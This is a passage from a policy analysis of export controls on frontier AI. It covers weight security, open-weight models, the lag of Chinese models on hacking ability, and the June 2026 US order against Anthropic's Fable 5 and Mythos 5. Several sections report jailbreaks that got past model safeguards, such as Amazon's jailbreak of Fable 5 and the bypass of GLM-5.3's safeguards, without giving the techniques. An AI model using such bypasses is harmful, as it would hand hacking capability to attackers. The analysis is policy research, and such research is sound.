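| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

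The training run priced earlier would cost about $240 million, so a government that wanted the resulting model would spend far less on a $10 million operation to get it. This makes level 4 a reasonable minimum for a model that matters to national security. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

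The laboratories' public commitments have been more modest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a security standard meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic required two people to approve access to the weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them, much as BIS had proposed. It did not promise to stop state programmes that specifically targeted it, or sophisticated insiders. That puts the standard below level 4 on RAND's scale, and arguably below level 3, which includes insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels directly, recommending level 2 for models that could give serious help with hacking or biological weapons and level 4 only for models that could fully automate AI research. Both companies set these standards for themselves, before Mythos.

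RAND's figures may also be getting out of date, because they measure an attacker's strength in people and months, and an attacker with good AI agents needs fewer of both. In autumn 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under twelve hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

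The other recent case involved an insider. On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of access to weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026).

Neither company found any access to weights, which is reassuring, and the Anthropic case suggests that the company keeps its weights well apart from its office software. But both companies were reporting on their own security, and a skilled state attacker would try not to leave signs. The OpenAI case also points to a risk that controls on weights would miss. A conversation between executives might reveal how the next model is being trained, and a rival with enough chips could use that knowledge to build its own. The Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer,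 in 2024 over this sort of material, accusing him of uploading hundreds of confidential files on Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

The better rule against theft is therefore a domestic security standard for any developer whose models show dangerous abilities in testing. The conditions in 4E091 could serve as a first draft. The standard would apply to copies of the weights in California as well as Dublin, regardless of anyone's nationality. It would also be less disruptive than most restrictions on models, because ordinary customers never handle the weights and would hardly notice it.

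### Weights that anyone can download

4E091 controlled closed weights but not published ones because, as the National Law Review explains, the EAR generally do not apply to technology or software that anyone can obtain without restriction. An American developer would have needed a licence to give its weights to one bank in India, and would probably have been refused, but could have published them for the whole world without a licence. BIS also stated in its security guidelines for approved data centres that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

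*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes BIS for setting out to control weights and then exempting most of them. BIS exempted them because, in January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also valued open weights because small research groups used them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching.

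The risks in that comparison have grown since then. Kimi K3 is far stronger than any model BIS could have had in mind, although open models still trail the best closed ones. Publishing weights is also irreversible, as NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

The current administration has so far left open models alone. Its framework for voluntary government review of frontier models, completed in August 2026, apparently does not cover them, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* (2026). The article suggests that officials want more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones. The Daily Signal reported that officials told AI executives that month that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Reviewing closed models but not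 open ones is hard to defend on safety grounds, because only a closed model's developer can still correct a mistake after release.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints, the most obvious being chips. A Chinese company that downloads a trillion-weight model still needs hardware to run it for thousands of users, and the November rule limits how much computing power it can rent from data centres outside the United States. Chip controls do little to stop a small group from running the model on two servers.

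The other opportunity comes before publication, when a single company still holds the file. BIS has two precedents for controlling what people post online. Some developers who publish encryption code that uses non-standard methods must notify BIS and the NSA. Since 2020, anyone posting files that let a machine produce a gun has needed a licence, even though posting them makes them public. BIS could write a similar rule for weights above some level of tested ability, requiring either a licence or notice and a short period for testing.

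A US rule on publishing weights could delay American releases, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. If Meta or Amazon had to wait and Moonshot did not, users abroad would download Moonshot's model. The rule would therefore help most when an American model was clearly more dangerous than anything already available, and very little when it only matched Kimi K3. BIS could reuse its old test for closed models and exempt any release no more capable than the best model already published.

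### Whether licensing weights would violate the First Amendment

A rule that requires permission to publish also raises a constitutional problem. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats free-speech protection for computer code as a real barrier to restricting open weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

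The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before posting his encryption program online. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. A second appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. A third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

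Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code. Programmers learn ideas by reading one another's code, but nobody can read a trillion numbers, and no person wrote them. Like the DVD program, weights make a computer perform a task. But researchers also publish weights so that others can examine and criticise a model, much as scientists share data. A court could accept both points and ask whether the restriction was narrow enough for its purpose.

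The strength of the constitutional objection also depends on how developers share the weights. A confidential sale to a foreign company is a commercial transfer of a useful product, and export law has long regulated such transfers of technical data. The objection to 4E091 was therefore rather weak, since the control covered only weights that developers kept secret. The objection becomes serious when the government stops someone from releasing a model to the public.

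If weights count as speech, the export licensing system would need changes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and, if it wants to forbid a film, must go to court and prove its case, with a prompt ruling from the judge. In export licensing, by contrast, agencies have up to 90 days to decide on an application or escalate it to the president, the applicant must make the case, and Congress has exempted the system from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

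Adding the protections that Vagle wants would be a small burden compared with losing the whole rule in court. BIS could have, say, thirty days to test a model. The developer could then publish it unless a judge agreed that the government had shown a specific danger. Judges can hear secret evidence in private. A fixed deadline would also help developers plan releases.

Citing national security does not guarantee that the government would win in court. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. The government could also end up dropping a case over an American model's weights if a comparable Chinese model came out before the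 judge ruled, because there would be little left to protect.

### China's draft and the line between technology and services

China's draft Announcement No. 48, dated October 16, 2026, would apply export controls to weights above certain thresholds but exempt access through an API. China's technology trade rules already require exporters to register contracts, even for technology that needs no licence.

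The draft treats weights as technology that leaves the country and API access as a service that its provider performs at home. Although the two governments agree on little about AI, BIS made the same distinction in 2025. It controlled where weights were stored but placed no new restrictions on applications and APIs, and wrote that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced American models through them.

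The boundary makes sense if the provider keeps control of a model it only rents out. That assumes that customers cannot copy much of the model from its answers, and that the provider uses its control to stop dangerous requests. The evidence on distillation weakens the first assumption, although a student model trained on those answers is not a full copy. The hacking campaigns run through Claude weaken the second, since some operators had already broken into their targets' systems by the time Anthropic stopped them.

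The second assumption is safer for Beijing than for Washington. Chinese AI companies work under close state supervision, and officials can tell them whom to serve, while American providers mostly decide for themselves how carefully to screen their users. If the United States exempted API access from export controls and did nothing else, it would rely on each company's own safeguards to prevent misuse of the kind of access that hackers have used most.

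Whether the line suits the United States therefore depends on the aim. It fits if the aim is to keep the complete model out of a rival's hands, or to have the world use American AI instead of Chinese. It does not address hacking or pathogens, where a single answer may be enough to enable harm, so those risks need duties on the provider that apply whether or not anything counts as an export. Adding those duties would still be better than stretching a control on weights to cover every conversation.

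The Chinese draft could also affect the United States directly. If Beijing applied its thresholds to publication as well as private transfers, Chinese developers might stop releasing their strongest models. That would reduce the supply of dangerous open weights in a way no American rule could, but American companies that build products on those models would lose access to the next versions.

Some deployments are both a service and a transfer of technology. When an American developer places a private copy of its model in a cloud region in Frankfurt, the customer there buys a service, but the weights themselves are in Germany. Under 4E091 this counted as an export, and the developer could make it without a licence only after making sure that the building was secure. A new rule that separated technology from services would need the same provision, because the weights could be stolen in Frankfurt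 even if the customer's contract called the deployment a service.

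## How long denial keeps a capability from a rival

Denying a rival access to an American model's weights or answers works only until the rival can get an equally good model elsewhere. Whether denial is worth its drawbacks depends largely on how long that takes and what defenders do in the meantime. Recent estimates of the delay range from two to ten months, mostly because researchers measure different abilities in different ways.

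### Defining the gap

Suppose a closed model first reaches some level of ability on date *t*<sub>C</sub>, and a denied user can first get a model of that level on date *t*<sub>D</sub>. Denial can buy at most

*G* = *t*<sub>D</sub> − *t*<sub>C</sub>.

Researchers usually take *t*<sub>D</sub> to be the day a developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, because after that no government can keep that model from anyone.

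Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to an index that combines many tests. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

The 64 days are closer to the delay that denying a rival Fable 5.1 would have caused. But they are a minimum for the abilities that K3.1 Pro newly made available, because closed models had passed the levels just below its score even earlier. No downloadable model yet matches Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368 on the index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

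On the other hand, some users can get access to a model before its weights are published. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while giving selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Chinese intelligence service could presumably ask for early access too.

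### The latest estimates

Several groups have tested the leading open models on hacking. Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index to date GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models across five fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the cyber gap in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and followed it in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

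| Open model, and when its weights came out | Ability tested | Delay behind the closed frontier | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields combined | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | All fields combined | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Hacking | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
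| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | Many fields combined | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | Attacks on three simulated networks | About 5 months | AISI |
| Amazon Ergo, December | Many fields combined | 175 days | Raschka |

The cyber figures matter most for a rule aimed at hackers, and they are roughly four to seven months. The last cyber result is the most relevant to policy because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model and one of the two in the June order. If that order had stayed in force and worked perfectly, it would have kept this level of ability from foreign hackers for about five months.

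### Why the estimates disagree

The simplest way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to find the earliest closed model with the same score on one benchmark. This can understate the gap, because developers choose which results to publish and public test questions leak into training data. V4 Pro was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were secret. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

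Whether Chinese or American models come out ahead can depend on the benchmark. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and in July Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test in which K3 had to turn 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

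Composite indices reduce this problem by pooling many tests. CAISI treats models like pupils and tasks like exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*<sub>j</sub>, and the chance of success is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *δ*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model should succeed about 7% of the time. The formula relies on one number to describe a model, which can overstate or understate how far the model trails the frontier in a particular skill. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while K3.1 Pro looks further behind.

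Tests of a specific ability avoid the averaging, but their tasks are few and artificial. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models in July, so it probably overstated the gap a little. Price matters too, because one long attempt on a test network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hacker who needs only one success could run the weaker model about 70 times for the same money.

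Safeguards cause a larger distortion. The joint British and American test measured the American models' full ability with their safeguards switched off, but an ordinary customer cannot switch them off. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but anyone who holds GLM-5.3's weights can remove its refusals. A hacker without special access may already find the best open model more useful than a stronger closed one that refuses.

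### What six months are worth

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious security flaws that older models cannot. Defenders get the model at release and repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months. The government denies hostile users access, but a share *e* of them get it anyway, and after *G* months everyone can download an equally capable model. Harm is measured in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw open to attackers for one month.

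If *h* is six months and attackers have the model from the start, the flaws add up to about 8,700 flaw-months, half of them in the first six months. With a six-month gap and 20% of hostile users evading the ban, denial removes four-fifths of that half, or 40% of the harm. In general it prevents the share

*P* = (1 − *e*)(1 − 2<sup>−*G*/*h*</sup>).

| Defenders repair half the flaws every | Hostile users who evade | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
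|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 1 month | 60% | 35% | 39% | 40% |
| 6 months | 20% | 23% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 months | 60% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| 24 months | 20% | 7% | 13% | 23% |
| 24 months | 60% | 3% | 6% | 12% |

The repair rates are illustrative. One month might suit a browser that updates itself, and 24 months might suit old hospital or factory equipment. With a three-month gap, a six-month repair time and 20% evasion, the benefit is 23%. Doubling the gap raises it to 40%, while cutting the repair time to one month instead raises it to 70%. Washington also has more influence over repairs in American hospitals than over Moonshot's release dates. The evading share should be weighted by the harm each user could do, and state hackers could do the most harm and are the most likely to evade.

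The formula assumes that denial does not slow the defenders. If the ban also shuts out foreign software companies and the repair time rises from six months to twelve while the ban lasts, the benefit of the six-month denial falls from 40% to 18%. With 60% evasion, total harm is 6% higher than with no denial.

A flaw also stays open until users install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 was given fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000, after the researchers had spent over $100,000 on setup and testing. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar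 attempts on Chrome failed. Companies that find flaws with a restricted model but take weeks to deliver the published fixes may show attackers which flaws to target.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that opportunistic attackers still get by on flaws that are years old. Denying a new model to the many criminals who do not need new flaws changes little, and giving their victims more time to make repairs helps only if the victims use it. The calculation also does not apply to biology, where a new vaccine may take far longer than six months and denial would mostly postpone the danger.

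### Two readings of a short gap

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the agencies to believe that nobody can now restrict the capability behind such attacks to well-meaning users, and agrees with them.

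Even a short gap may be worth protecting, because the first months of denial prevent the most harm. With a six-month repair time and no evasion, the first month prevents 11% of the harm and the twelfth only 3%. This favors restricting a model before its general release, while defenders already have it, rather than afterward. A ban on Mythos 5 imposed now would deny little to a hacker who can run K3.1 Pro. Any order denying access should therefore lapse once an equally capable model is available to download.

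Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic used its lead this way. It gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable abilities. However, vulnerabilities still have to be repaired after they are found, and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

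Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted that the lead mattered much. A month after GLM-5.3 was released, he saw little public evidence of new harm, and he argued that releasing Mythos openly in April would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster. In late October, he revisited this view after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely held it but was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

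Neither the quiet month nor the noisy one settles the argument. The quiet month could mean that the capability was less dangerous than Anthropic feared, or that defenders had fixed the worst flaws in time. Disclosures are also a poor measure of attacks, because defenders make many of them.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model three months behind the leader can complete tasks about 60% as long as the leader can, and a model six and a half months behind can complete tasks about a third as long.

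### Whether the gap could widen

The past trend is a weak guide to how far open models will lag. Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated from a narrowing gap that they would catch up on December 3, 2026, but that day Raschka found the best of them 93 days behind. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. AISI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July, and says it has broadly held since.

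Stopping distillation would probably widen the gap between American and Chinese models, but perhaps not by much in hacking. The Decoder wrote that Kimi K3's weak cyber results supported the accusation that Moonshot had copied Fable. A model trained on Fable's answers would learn little of what Fable refuses to show. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. That method requires chips and engineers, but not answers from American models.

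Tighter chip controls might lengthen the delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, and that new capacity doubles every nine months. The sevenfold American lead is nearly three doublings, so if computing power alone determined ability, Chinese models would be about two years behind, rather than two to eight months. Each doubling of the lead therefore seems to have added one to three months to the delay. Very roughly, the stricter enforcement that Rhodium Group modelled, which would double the projected lead in 2027, might add another one to three months. The figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the November rule now limits.

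Access to chips does not guarantee a better model. Amazon faces no American export controls, yet its best open model still trails Moonshot's. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert called it surprising that closed developers' advantage in computing had not widened their lead. He suggested that they could widen it by training on feedback from their many users, which open developers mostly don't see.

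American developers' true lead may be larger than the public one because they have unreleased models. Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic and OpenAI recently found cryptographic weaknesses using models nobody else could use. The public gap is still the right measure for a rule on customers, because an unreleased model has no customers to deny. The hidden lead helps defenders only if the developer uses the model to find and repair flaws before releasing it. Chinese developers may also have better models than they publish, so the gap between the two governments could be larger or smaller than public releases suggest.

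### Measurements that would change the answer

Researchers could measure most of the uncertain quantities within a year:

- How soon does an open model match each restricted one on secret tests of the dangerous ability itself? With a six-month repair time and 20% evasion, a one-month gap would prevent about 9% of the harm and a one-year gap 60%, so a consistent result near either end should move most people.
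- How quickly do users install repairs for the flaws that restricted models find? Counts of flaws found or reported cannot answer this. If half are still open after two years, even a six-month lead is worth little.
- How many hostile users get in anyway? Testers could try to buy access from blocked countries through resellers, and investigators could record which models attackers used. Evasion above about 60% would make a ban hard to justify, especially if it slowed foreign defenders.
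- Did successful break-ins rise after GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro came out, and did they rise less in software that defenders had already checked with Mythos? A clear difference would be the best evidence that a head start works. If neither group saw a rise, Lambert's original view would look right.
- Do Chinese models released in 2027 fall further behind? American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn and BIS tightened the chip rules in November, so a wider gap alone would not reveal which measure had worked. Comparing skills that are easy to copy with skills that take heavy computing to train would help to separate them.

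## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The United States has used export controls to keep an AI model from foreigners only once, for 18 days in June 2026. Officials justified the order by saying that a safeguard on one model had failed and that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might get hold of both models. The order was poorly suited to dealing with either a product fault or the risk of foreign access.

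### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its safety depended mainly on classifiers meant to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited the risk mainly by giving it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

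Accounts differ on the dates because Anthropic has used the name Mythos for more than one model. In April it gave selected companies Claude Mythos Preview. The law firm HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, but MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as a separate model, available to organisations that already had the Preview, at less than half the price. The June order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so Glasswing members could apparently keep using the Preview.

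### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

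The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to repair the fault or withdraw the models. An is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

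Like other deemed-export rules, the order did not apply to permanent residents, although several news reports said that it reserved the models for American citizens. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet is an export. Legion, a legal technology company, took that question to court on June 23.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Although the licence requirement was gone, Anthropic was still consulting the government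 before restoring access for other Glasswing members, including foreign ones.

### The two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. Sacks wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the fault. An unnamed senior official was harsher in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's version comes from its two public statements and an unnamed person close to the company who spoke to FOX Business.

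| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the fault | Amazon and five other companies | Amazon |
| What it exposed | The full hacking abilities of the stronger model | A few minor flaws, already known |
| What officials asked for | A repair, or withdrawal | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, with no details of the fault |
| How Anthropic responded | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do either | It never refused to repair anything |

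The accounts of the calls conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic may have been willing to fix the fault but not to withdraw a product over something it considered trivial, and officials may have taken that as a refusal to do anything.

Anthropic says its tests confirmed that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which its first statement had left out. But it says every model it tested could do the same, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the capability Amazon demonstrated added almost no risk, and no American order could have kept foreigners from getting the same help from Moonshot.

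Those tests cover only the results in Amazon's report. A technique that gets a model to reveal easy flaws might also get it to reveal hard ones, and officials claimed that this one gave access to all of the stronger model's capabilities. Testers could have settled the question by trying the technique on a task that only Mythos 5 can complete. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but neither side published such a test with its account.

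The other public evidence mostly favours Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view matters because, according to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that assessing the models was CAISI's job. But CAISI could still have thought that the strong safeguards had one dangerous gap, and the public has only Anthropic's summary of its opinion.

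Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it relied on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He did not say what the evaluation found.

### Suspected Chinese access

The day after the order, Albergotti (2026) reported a second motive for it in the Semafor article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told him that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

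Lutnick's letter partly supports the story. Reuters obtained a copy, and the Miami Herald published its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Foreign access was therefore an official reason for the order, not just an anonymous source's claim, though the stated risk is not evidence that anyone had gained access.

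The Washington Post added details two days after Albergotti's report. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials checking the additions found a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of the Post's reporting, the discovery damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* notes that the Post relied on two anonymous White House officials. Gizmodo points out that the Post belongs to Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, and that the story drew attention away from Amazon's part in the order.

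A source close to Anthropic supported some of this, telling Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to cut off a telecommunications company and that it had quickly done so. Other news outlets identified that company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The dates don't fit SK Telecom very well either, because Asia Business Daily reports that it joined Glasswing only in June.

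On June 26, Semafor reported that the government was concerned Anthropic had released Mythos to partners "too closely linked to China". This claim is weaker than the one in Albergotti's first report and may refer to the same events. It is fairly well established that officials distrusted one of Anthropic's chosen partners, but no public evidence shows that the Chinese government, or anyone working for it, used Mythos.

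Even if the suspicion was correct, it only weakly justifies the order. Anthropic had removed the telecommunications company on request, without an export control. The telecommunications company also seems to have had access to the Preview, since Anthropic cut it off before or at about the time Mythos 5 came out. The order did not name the Preview.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

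*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three promises by Anthropic. The company agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic acknowledged that it was already doing some of this work.

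It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

The first question is essentially about marginal risk. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on it if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, so the scale favors Anthropic's argument. The scale is still sensible, but government testers should do the scoring when a developer's own product is at issue.

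None of these published promises would keep foreigners from using Fable 5. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address access by foreign nationals. HSF Kramer reports that the company did amend its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this data, it could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers. That would make such an order less disruptive at home, and therefore easier for the government to issue.

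### Whether nationality was the right line

The order makes little sense as a response to a fault in a product. If Anthropic had been able to identify every foreign user on June 12, it could have complied by blocking them and leaving Fable 5 unchanged. The jailbreak would still have worked for every American, including criminals, while a hospital's security team in London would have lost access to the model. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States could have kept using it, but a Canadian engineer visiting Seattle could not have.

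Nationality is more relevant to the second reason, since military intelligence officers work for particular governments. But they can evade a ban by using proxy accounts, as the distillers did. The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick described. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the rule he cited covers military intelligence users from a short list of countries. He applied it to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military use the models would serve.

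The government soon stopped using nationality to decide who could use the models. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick let foreign employees of selected organisations use Mythos 5. Four days later, he let Anthropic restore Fable 5 to users worldwide, after the company had changed a classifier that applies to all of them.

The order makes most sense as a product recall carried out under export law. Sacks's condition for ending it was a repair, as a manufacturer would expect in a recall. It also worked as a recall in practice, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. The best defence of the officials is that they believed the fault was dangerous and used the power they had because no law had been written for recalling a model. But that defence covers only Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and relied on choosing who could use it, so a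 way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from companies that were using it to repair software.

### What a better order would have needed

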